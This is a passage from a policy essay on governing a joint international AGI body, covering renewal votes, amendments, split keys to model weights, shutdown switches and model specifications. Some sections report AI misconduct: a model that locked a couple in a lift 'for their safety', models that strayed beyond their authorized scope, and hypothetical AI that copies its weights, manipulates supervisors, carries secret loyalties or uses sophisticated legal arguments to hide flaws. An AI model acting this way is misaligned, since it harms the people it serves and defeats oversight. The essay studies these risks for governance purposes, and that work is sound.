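On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, gave notice. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue sanctions relief. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained (Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025)). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, which failed by the same vote (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025)). The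 UN put the sanctions back into effect on 27 September.

No member needed a veto in September because so few supported sanctions relief. But the default still decided the outcome, because under the ordinary rule Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to restore the sanctions, even with the same nine votes in favor.

Russia and China rejected the result. They regarded the European notice as invalid, so in their view the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 reached its expiry date in October. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out the opposing view that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired and all the earlier measures returned. Each side relies on a provision of the same resolution, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

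The UN and Western governments consider the sanctions still in force, but the dispute has left almost nobody to monitor them. The committee that oversees them had no chair and had not met in the year since its revival, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported on 10 September. Russia's ambassador told the Council that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

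A panel of experts was supposed to investigate violations, but Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although 11 members supported it (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)). The mandate was due to expire on 26 September (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). Russia had ended the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its renewal in March 2024.

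Iran's sanctions have two defaults. The restrictions continue unless the Security Council ends them, so Russia and China could not remove them. The panel's mandate lapsed unless the Council renewed it, so they could end it by vetoing the renewal.

A joint AGI body could use snapback against its own board, so that members who broke a rule could not block enforcement as easily as under MacAskill's draft. The charter could let any founder give notice that the board had deployed a model unlawfully. Permission to run the model would then end after a waiting period unless two-thirds of the votes supported continuing it. The waiting period would have to be much shorter than 30 days, and an outside judge would have to rule quickly on whether the notice was valid. Otherwise the board could do what Russia and China did and treat the notice as having no effect.

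### Who could end or keep Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's published draft, the United States holds 52% of the equity and the other eight founders together hold 15%. Countries in good standing, meaning non-members that respect the limits on training and do not attack members, share 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes are proportional to equity, and major decisions need two-thirds of the vote.

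The list of major decisions includes neither renewal nor termination. If a simple majority were enough for these, the United States could decide both alone. If the founders instead added them to the list, and every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just over the two-thirds required. Everyone except the United States would have 48%, so no coalition could renew or end the body without the United States.

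The default would determine what the United States could do alone.

| Charter rule | Could the United States end the body alone? | Could it keep the body going alone? | What could the others do without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The body ends unless two-thirds renew it | Yes | No | End it, with more than a third of the votes |
| The body continues unless two-thirds end it | No | Yes | Keep it going, with more than a third of the votes |
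| A simple majority decides | Yes | Yes | Neither |

Under the first rule, the United States would be in the same position as it was with the force in Lebanon. It could offer its partners a renewal on worse terms, and they would have to choose between those terms and losing the body. Under the second, it could use its reverse veto to keep an arrangement that gives it a majority on most decisions. The other members would have some power under either rule, but only if they acted together.

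These sums change if companies buy shares, because company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 points of equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5% of the vote, and could take every major decision alone. Company purchases of 22 points would be enough to give it that power.

The United States might also start with that much power. Under the draft, the 23% would be sold in stages, and those shares would have no owner to vote them before the first sale. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote. The draft gives them equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and they are not members. If they had no vote, companies would need to buy only 12 points to give the United States two-thirds.

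The drafters could avoid this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, not just of the shares that can vote. If companies then held the full 23%, the United States would still need almost 15 of the 25 percentage points that other countries held.

Requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, a rule found only in the main text of MacAskill's note, would be a stronger safeguard. Six of the nine would have to agree, however much equity each holds, so the United States would need five partners. Any four founders, such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, could block a decision. If the charter expired unless renewed, those four could also end the body by blocking renewal.

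### Changing the purpose clause

If an amendment gets less than two-thirds of the votes, the old text stays, so the United States would have a reverse veto over every clause. Even if all the other members agreed, they could not tighten a loosely worded purpose without US support.

The United States could change the purpose more easily than its partners could. It would need about 14.7 points from other voters. The eight other founders could together provide them with a third of a point to spare, so if almost any one of them refused, the United States would have to find votes elsewhere. If other countries bought the 23%, their votes and the American ones would come to 75%, which would be enough without the founders. The United States and a single country that bought 15 points could also amend the treaty, even if everyone else voted against it.

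Suppose the two of them wanted to replace the aim of benefiting all of humanity with benefiting members. The other founders and the countries in good standing would have 25% between them, too little to stop the change. The rule in the main text would stop it if four founders objected, but would give the countries in good standing no say, even though they would lose the most.

Some charters protect a few clauses more strongly than the rest. The World Bank's, for example, requires every member's consent to change the right to withdraw or the limit on members' liability for the Bank's debts. A joint AGI body could protect the clauses that define its purpose and banned uses in the same way. But one member could then stop the others from correcting a mistake, such as a ban that turned out to prevent the body from helping hospitals during a cyberattack.

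A high threshold for amendments also makes reinterpretation more attractive, as it did at the World Bank. The United States could use its ordinary majority to decide that "beneficial" covered something new. The founders could prevent this by setting the same threshold for disputed interpretations as for amendments, or by leaving the disputes to a court.

### Other ways to design a renewal

A charter could raise the threshold for each renewal. The first might need a simple majority, the second two-thirds and the third 85%, the threshold the IMF uses for major decisions. The body would then need wider support as its AI became more powerful. With MacAskill's shares, the United States could approve the first renewal alone, but would need 14.7 percentage points from others for the second and 33 for the third. Even at 85%, the other founders' votes might not be needed, because the United States,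 the countries in good standing and the buyers would together hold exactly that share.

Rising thresholds would also make it easier for a small group to demand favours in exchange for its votes. If the founders worried more about a body that nobody could close, they could use a continuing mandate and lower the threshold for ending it at each successive vote. This is close to Caron's idea, because the original charter would phase out the reverse veto.

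Short extensions give members more time without forcing them to choose between making the body permanent and closing it. The 16 months that France obtained for the force in Lebanon at least allowed an orderly departure. But extensions can become routine, and a member that dislikes the body can use each new deadline to seek more concessions. Russia did this with UN aid deliveries into northwestern Syria. It got the Council to shorten the authorization to six months in 2022, then vetoed a longer renewal in July 2023, and the authorization lapsed. The founders could limit the number of extensions and, as ITER's agreement does, their total length.

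A charter could also let some powers lapse before others. The text in UN Peacekeeping's *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025) ends the Lebanon force's operations on 31 December 2026 and gives it a year to withdraw. During that year it may still protect its personnel, evacuate casualties and, within its capacities, help protect civilians. After that, only a small guard may stay while the UN disposes of what is left.

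A joint AGI body could stop training new models first and then phase out the models in use, to give hospitals and power companies time to switch. The people guarding the model weights and the outside inspectors would have to stay until the end. The sanctions on Iran show the danger of doing this in the wrong order, because the inspectors' mandate needed a new vote while the rules they were meant to check did not. The charter could let the body's power to train models lapse unless members renewed it, and keep the inspectors in place unless members voted to remove them.

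All of these designs still leave renewal to the governments that control the body. An expiry date does little when the person who holds a power also renews it, as American emergency powers show. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have kept extending the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. The president also has a reverse veto, because he can veto a vote by Congress to end an emergency, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

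The founders could give the decision to a separate organization of experts, as Finke proposes for limits on AI development. The experts could judge the dangers better than most diplomats, but Finke points out that governments might weigh those dangers differently, for instance by giving more weight to mass unemployment. Those governments might then see the experts' power as a threat to their sovereignty and refuse to join.

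National legislatures would have a stronger claim to decide. The charter could lapse unless the legislatures of six of the nine founding countries approved its renewal. Each legislature would have one vote, so the US would get no extra weight for its equity. The votes would also give opposition parties a chance to question their governments in public. Legislators often follow their own governments, though, and they would need model information that the body had good reason to keep secret. The US Congress could not end the body alone under this rule, but it could still refuse to fund American participation.

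## What changes when the body controls the most capable AI

Members of existing organizations could often enforce a charter, or at least penalize a breach, because the organization depended on them for money, troops and the land it worked on. They could also leave, could see most of what it did, and usually had time to object before the harm became permanent. Hardly any of this power came from the charter's wording. A joint AGI body might start out just as dependent on its members but become less so as its AI improved.

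### Money, territory and exit

France and the Soviet Union could put pressure on the UN by refusing to pay for peacekeeping because the UN had little income of its own. A joint AGI body would also need a lot of money at first. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. He proposes that the body sell part of its equity in stages to pay for successive runs, so investors who disliked its conduct could refuse to buy the next batch. They would lose that power once the body's revenue covered the cost of its next run. Members would by then receive a share of the profits, so a government that objected to a lucrative deployment would lose income if its objection succeeded.

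Host countries' control of their territory would last longer. The UN force in Suez left in 1967 because Egypt asked it to. MacAskill would put half of the body's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, whose police could enter a data centre and cut off the electricity. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes a similar suggestion for a plan in which companies with shareholders around the world would develop AGI. If the United States broke its promises, other governments could seize the data centres on their soil as a last resort. But if Germany raided a data centre on its soil, copies of the model would keep running in America, and the American government could seize its own half just as easily.

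Outsiders would have even less power over the body. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that a government can restrain a private AI company because it has far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. Nobody has these advantages over a project that governments run themselves. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment, but a coalition would have more military power than a single country and might include the whole chip supply chain.

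A threat to leave is credible if a country can manage without the organization or start another one. MacAskill's draft would make both difficult. A former member that trained a model above the threshold without permission would lose its good standing and all AI-related trade. It might not be able to buy the hardware anyway, because access to frontier chips is a benefit of membership. MacAskill lists threats that could persuade the United States to join, including a rival "Airbus for AGI" and a refusal to supply chip-making machines. Once countries had joined, they would find it much harder to threaten a rival project. The Netherlands could still withhold its machines, but that would only delay future data centres, since the chips already installed would keep working.

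The United States could leave much more easily, so exit would be most useful to the member that the others most needed to restrain.

### Secrecy and dependence

Members also have to know about a breach before they can object to it. A 2026 investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how hard that can be even when the developer cooperates. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks there examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November they concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because of AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR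 acknowledged the public had to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

A joint AGI body would have fewer competitors, but fear of theft by non-members would give it at least as good a reason for secrecy. Members could not rely on its released products to learn what it was doing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the gains at Anthropic to unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Inspectors who could test only the body's released models would also struggle to detect a change of pace.

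Even a member that discovered a breach might hesitate to act on it if its hospitals, tax office and cyber defences ran on the body's models. Its officials would know that the body could cut them off, even if it never threatened to. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Members could not do this with the most capable AI, because their treaty would have made the body its only provider. They could keep their freedom to object by running essential services on weaker models from other providers, but those services would perform worse.

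### How much AI could change during a lawsuit

Courts that review international organizations take months or years. METR's time horizon is one way to compare this with the pace of AI. METR gives models tasks that people have been timed on. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over a longer period that starts with much older models.

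| Disputed act and the ruling on it | Months between them | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at 196 days each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election of IMCO's safety committee, 1959–60 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| First EU ban on tobacco advertising, 1998–2000 | 27 | 7 | 4 |
| Creation of the tribunal that tried Tadić, 1993–95 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| EU directive on minimum wages, 2022–25 | 37 | 9 | 6 |
| European Central Bank's bond purchases, 2015–20 | 62 | 15 | 10 |
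| UN force in Suez, 1956–62 | 68 | 17 | 11 |

Fifteen doublings multiply the time horizon by about 33,000. If a model could do one-hour tasks when a five-year case began, models at the end could do tasks that take a person about 16 years of full-time work. At the slower rate, they could do tasks that take about four months. The two results differ by a factor of about 50, so neither is much use as a forecast.

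The time-horizon measure has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so doublings are not equal steps in ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

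A more serious doubt is whether progress on these tasks carries over to messier work. In November METR added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. It also argues that the length of task AI can handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart's trend predicts. If Naam is right, a five-year lawsuit would be less dangerous than the figure of fifteen doublings suggests.

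Judicial review would still be too slow. Anthropic finished training three models in roughly four months, so a newer model could have replaced one of them even during an appeal as short as Tadić's, which took under eight weeks. Judges might end up ruling on a model that nobody used any more. They would do better to rule on a practice, such as deploying models without the required vote, so that the judgment also covered the model's replacement. A tribunal could use AI to review the evidence faster, but the body it was judging would control the most capable model.

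Members could also tie their reviews to advances in the technology rather than fixed dates. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends reports to a project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows by a set amount. In the company policies it surveyed, OpenAI repeated its tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The paper also describes an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Members would still have to agree on how to respond to a warning, which is harder than sending one.

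A pause would give countries time to negotiate. Forethought has proposed that when AI crosses certain thresholds, the United States should stop frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties. A month is short compared with the four years Intelsat's members needed, and Forethought is unsure whether the plan could be enforced.

### Three sources of breach

A charter for a joint AGI body would have to deal with breaches by its dominant member, by its managers or contractor, and by the AI itself. A limit that works against one may not work against the others.

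MacAskill and Hadshar think that shared control makes a dictatorship less likely, and illustrate this with a calculation. If each leader has a 20% chance of being authoritarian, and four of them would have to conspire, the chance that all four are authoritarian is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. That works only if all four must agree. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would have a majority of votes, so for ordinary decisions the chance would still be 20%. The calculation also treats the leaders as independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader commenting on the article, objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own political opponents. Several members could therefore elect similar leaders at about the same time.

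High voting thresholds and bans that protect one member from another directly address this source of breach. An expiry date does less, because the American data centres would remain after it passed.

The managers and the contractor would have less formal power than any government but much better access to the AI. Davidson and colleagues describe how a few senior people could use exclusive access to AI for strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking until they could seize power. Their paper *AI-enabled coups* also warns that a chief executive could use AI to give other systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. They consider the danger greatest when one project is far ahead of the rest, which is what a ban on outside training is meant to achieve.

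Ultra vires review would not help much against a secret loyalty, because a court reviews decisions and nobody would have put the decision to create one to a vote. Three of the safety features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help more: a board of technical experts with the authority to approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems, a specialized internal audit team, and a channel through which engineers can raise concerns anonymously and have a representative argue their case. Her report concerns a project run by the US government, where Congress would give the board its authority and American law would protect whistleblowers. A joint body's charter would have to provide both the authority and the protection. The channel should also reach every founding government, in case a concern is about the people running the project.

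The members could dismiss a contractor that broke the rules, but after several years of a ban on outside training, they might not find another company whose staff knew how to do the job.

Charter limits would affect the AI system only through the people who decide whether to train, test, run or shut it down. The system would not be a party to the treaty, so nobody could deter it with a fine or the loss of a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could become dangerous before deployment, for example by copying its weights to outside computers, speeding up research beyond what people can follow, or manipulating its supervisors. A vote on deployment might therefore come too late.

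| Limit | Against the dominant member | Against managers or the contractor | Against the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted purpose with court review | Useful if the court is independent and quick | Useful against open decisions, but not secret ones | Little effect |
| Banned uses | Strongest where a breach would hurt other members | Depends on audits and whistleblowers | Depends on training and testing |
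| Expiry date or renewal vote | Removes legal authority, but not computers on its soil | Ends contracts and access, if someone enforces this | No effect unless people shut it down |
| Approval before each training run | Useful if that member cannot approve the run alone | Useful, if the reviewers get honest test results | The most direct of these limits, but only if tests reveal the danger |

### Anthropic's pause pledge

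MacAskill's list of major decisions includes deployment but not the start of a training run. To cover development, his draft requires the project to follow "a responsible scaling policy", which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It promised to add stricter safeguards as its models reached set levels of ability, and to pause if it could not add them in time. It dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

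Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment had never been absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for catastrophe. The second extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The company's main argument for dropping the commitment was that it would fall behind less careful developers if it stopped alone. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had been slow to act, that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without help, and that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected.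 Its models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but this did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory study was finished.

This is evidence that a developer may abandon a limit it set for itself just as the limit begins to matter. Anthropic needed no outsider's consent, and it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times between April and July. But the company kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not have kept.

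A joint AGI body's charter would be harder to change than Anthropic's policy, because members would need a coalition to amend it, while Anthropic could rewrite its policy alone. The ban on training elsewhere would also remove much of the competitive pressure that was Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy, but China or another non-member could still be a serious competitor.

The thresholds would still be ambiguous. Anthropic's revised policy has a threshold for AI that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that this threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR had measured the acceleration against a different period, from March 2024 to October 2025, so there is room to disagree. Williams and Freund add that a developer has a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing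 so triggers expensive safeguards. The board of a joint AGI body would have the same reason, even if the policy had been adopted by a two-thirds vote. Someone other than the board or its contractor should decide when a threshold has been reached.

### Why members might uphold the limits

MacAskill expects coalition members to demand checks because each will fear that the others could leave it powerless. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a group of them is safer than one of them chosen at random. The argument from fear is stronger because it does not require anyone to be virtuous. It also applies better to this body than to most, because one member's secret control of the models would endanger all the others.

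Fear can also make governments break rules. A member that expects the others to cheat may try to take control first, particularly if whoever moves first wins permanently. Checks help only if members can see that the others are complying.

A written charter would make it easier for objectors to act together. Without one, a Dutch minister, a Japanese legislator and an engineer in the laboratory might each dislike the board's actions but disagree about whether they were serious enough to resist. If the charter plainly forbade entering foreign computers without permission, all three could recognize a breach without consulting one another. A vague word such as "beneficial" would not help them do this.

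Bostrom would rather rely on property law than on a newly invented system of government for AGI, because property law is well established and many powerful people already have a stake in it. A new charter would have no such history, so its founders would have to hope that it gained support before its first serious test, which is more likely if AI improves slowly. MacAskill and Hadshar say that a project's power over the rest of the world would depend on how fast and how far its AI improved, and on whether the project still needed outsiders. If models continue to lag in judgment, the body will need its staff, suppliers and members' cooperation for longer.

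The founders may also have reason to agree on limits early, because people accept a rule more readily when they do not know whether it will restrain them or protect them. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer an interim arrangement because governments will understand AGI better later, but by then governments will also know who benefits from each rule. The founders could agree at the start on how to protect themselves from one another and leave the technical questions for later.

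This argument is weaker under MacAskill's plan, because everyone would already know that the United States would lead. But nobody would know who would be president when AGI arrived, or which company would have built it. An American senator who distrusted the next president would have much the same reason to want limits as the German or Japanese government.

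## Keys, computing power and model instructions as backing for a charter

Members that agree on limits may still break them later. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill therefore proposes measures that would make some breaches physically difficult as well as unlawful. Each founding member would hold part of the key that unlocks the model weights. The founders' leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and the AI's written instructions would forbid loyalty to any one country or person.

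Encryption, shut-off switches and written instructions for AI models all exist today, but using them to put a frontier model under the joint control of several governments is still a proposal. The draft treaty attached to the note provides for limits on the instructions but doesn't mention the split weights or the switches, so the founders would have to add both.

### Splitting the key to the weights

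MacAskill would encrypt the weights "if technically feasible" and distribute parts among the nine founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. He wants to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI.

Encryption scrambles the weights with a key, which is a very large number, and the founders can divide the key instead of the weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method for this, threshold secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a key of 5. A computer picks a random line that has a height of 5 at zero, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives the three people its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 5. One person alone can't, because a line through a single point can have any height at zero.

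For six of nine founders, the computer replaces the line with a random curve, y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵, where k is the key. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points are consistent with every possible key. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so that five holders learn nothing at all.)

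A split key would back the charter's rules on deploying a model and releasing its weights, because a board that ignored those rules would have only a scrambled file. But each country would hold one share of the key, whereas votes under the draft treaty are weighted by investment. Any six of the nine founders could unlock a model, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States. Its partners could therefore unlock a model against its wishes, although they could never outvote it. The United States might insist on a key that never works without its share, which would give it a veto as well as a majority.

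The protection is weakest once six founders have agreed, because computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. A readable copy then sits in the memory of chips in a particular country, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy it. That copy would still work even if all the other founders withdrew their consent the next day. The model is also exposed before encryption, because training produces readable weights and the contractor's engineers could keep a copy before anyone splits the key.

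*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes methods that could extend shared control to a model in use:

- Model splitting gives each party a different part of the weights, so that they have to run the model together.
- Secure multi-party computation lets the parties calculate a result without showing one another their parts.
- Homomorphic encryption allows computers to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
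- Secure hardware decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area of a chip.

Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption add much communication or calculation, which is a serious obstacle for very large models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* calls the use of secure hardware for this purpose hypothetical. Using such hardware would also require the founders to trust the chip's manufacturer and to keep the host country from tampering with the chip.

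In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) tested the security of model splitting by measuring how much training someone who holds part of a model needs to recover the missing part. They used models trained for image recognition and video games. Recovery was harder for models that had learned by trial and error than for those that had learned from labelled examples, and the difficulty depended more on which part was missing than on its size. The researchers concluded that splitting might suit models that are very expensive to train. An AGI model would be expensive to train, but the United States could use its half of the project's computers to attempt the retraining.

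### Switches and data centres in several countries

A shut-off switch can still work after decryption, when a split key no longer helps. MacAskill would give the leadership of every founding member access to the switches, but he does not say whether one member could use them alone.

With an ordinary off switch, a government that wanted the computers to stop when the charter expired would have to act, perhaps over the objections of the others. The founders could instead design the chips to run only while they receive fresh permission, which the founders would sign with their keys every week. The last permission would run out on the expiry date, so the computers would stop when the charter lapsed, even if the staff stayed on and no government acted.

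How many founders it takes to stop the computers determines who can threaten whom.

| Founders needed for a shutdown | What this allows | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Any founder can stop a breach alone | Any founder can threaten to cut off everyone's service |
| Four | A minority can stop the United States and its closest allies | Four founders can demand favours for keeping the service on |
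| Six | A broad coalition can stop a breach | The United States and three others can block a shutdown |
| Nine | Only unanimous founders can shut down the computers | The founder that broke the rules can refuse |

Requiring six founders to sign each permission would let any four stop the computers by refusing, since the remaining five could not sign alone. It would also match the rule for decryption. A switch that any single founder could use would be more dangerous, because one government could threaten to cut off hospitals in the other eight countries to win a trade dispute. A hacker trying to shut down the service would also need to break into only one of the nine governments.

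Letting a single founder order a short pause in training would be safer than letting it order a complete shutdown, because a pause costs money and delays work but does not cut off a hospital that uses the system. For a project run by the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends emergency pauses that either the technical staff or the leadership can trigger. A joint body could let any founder, or a group of the body's engineers, pause a training run for three days. Four founders would then have to agree to extend the pause.

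Every switch is vulnerable to the country whose territory it is in. The American government could disconnect the switches in its own data centres, or replace the chips that need permission. Placing half of the computers elsewhere would slow the training of a successor, but would do less to stop the use of a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

A stolen copy still needs chips, and governments can count those. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted to halt the development of superintelligence would allow groups of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant devices inside the chips to show whether they were training a model or running one.

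The same system would make it hard for a member of a joint AGI body to secretly use a stolen model on a large scale. It would not stop a government that expelled the inspectors and took over openly, but the other founders would know at once. Scher and colleagues concede that better AI or new ways of developing it could make their controls less effective.

### Instructions that restrict the AI

Split keys and switches apply to a whole model, so they cannot block a forbidden request while allowing a permitted one, but written instructions to the model could. Under MacAskill's draft, a two-thirds majority of votes can set constraints on the model specification, the document that describes how the AI should behave.

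Developers already write such documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is central to training the company's models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a clause under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. This clause is close to the ban on loyalty to one person that MacAskill wants. But Anthropic warns that the model's behaviour might not always match the document. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

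A related proposal is to train AI systems to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI agents that refuse illegal orders from "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the person in charge and they are likely to get away with it. The paper argues that governments should have to show that an agent follows the law before giving it a powerful role. An aspiring dictator now needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. Obedient AI would remove that obstacle, but law-following AI would preserve some of it. The paper also suggests chips that would run only certified agents, much as an iPhone's hardware lets Apple control which apps people can install.

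*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to agreements between states. An agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If that treaty were the charter of a joint AGI body, the agent could apply the charter's ban on entering foreign computers by refusing an official's request for such an attack, long before a court could hear a case. The article concedes that the agents available when it was written were too brittle and unreliable for this.

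### Who interprets an unclear clause

An AI system that applies a charter also has to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told the model that it controlled a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. In the scenario, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. The model locked them in the lift for their safety and released them only after the researchers told it that time had passed.

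Even systems that read the same detailed text often disagree about what it allows. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three AI judges OpenAI's complete model specification and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Where the five models' answers differed most, a majority of judges found problems with all five in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the answers differed least. The researchers designed the questions to set one value against another, so everyday requests should cause less trouble. But disputes over a charter would often involve such conflicts, for instance between protecting a hospital and staying out of a foreign computer.

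*Law-Following AI* considers whether an agent should rely on its own legal judgment or predict what a court would decide. Its own judgment might lead it to conclusions that hardly any lawyer would accept. Predicting a court is safer, provided the agent ignores its own ability to bribe judges or hide evidence. But many disputes never reach a court, and MacAskill's draft names no court whose rulings the AI could predict. If the AI simply followed the board's interpretation of the charter, the board could authorize a forbidden use by redefining it.

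*Treaty-Following AI* would leave final interpretation of the treaty to independent human experts. It also warns that a very capable system could defend its actions with legal arguments too sophisticated for people to notice the flaws. A system might also conclude that a treaty between states does not bind it because it is not a state. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the treaty covers the AI systems its members use.

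Longer instructions could help too, because an AI system can consult far more text than a busy official. A charter could list particular networks, military bases and undersea cables and rule on likely loopholes in advance, though the extra text might introduce new contradictions. Luxi He and colleagues tested two ways of reducing disagreement among AI judges on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the judges which method of interpretation to use both made their judgments more consistent. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, so the founders would need a tribunal that could correct them. If the AI doubted that the charter permitted an irreversible action, it could refuse and refer the question to that tribunal.

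### Who may change the instructions

An AI that faithfully obeys its instructions gives great power to whoever writes them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi notes that Anthropic's document does not specify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them, although he thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that calling such a document a constitution risks obscuring who has power over the AI and who is accountable for it.

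MacAskill's two-thirds rule partly addresses this, but it covers only the constraints on the specification. A simple majority could apparently write the rest of the specification, so the United States could decide by itself what counts as loyalty to one country. The founders could prevent this by requiring a two-thirds vote for any text that defines a constrained term.

Controlling the text would also not be enough, because a new sentence has no effect until someone uses it to train or instruct the model. In the method that He and colleagues describe, a copy of the model criticizes draft answers against the written principles, and developers train the model on the corrected answers. A contractor could leave every principle unchanged and still alter the trained model by changing the critic or choosing different examples. The members' engineers would therefore have to check the training as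 well as the text.

Anyone who obtained the weights could train the restrictions away. The draft treaty requires models that people cannot realistically alter to make them unsafe, but nobody can reliably guarantee this once an attacker has the weights. Instructions can restrain ordinary users of the body's service much better than they can restrain a government that has seized its data centres.

### Winding up an organization that owns AI models

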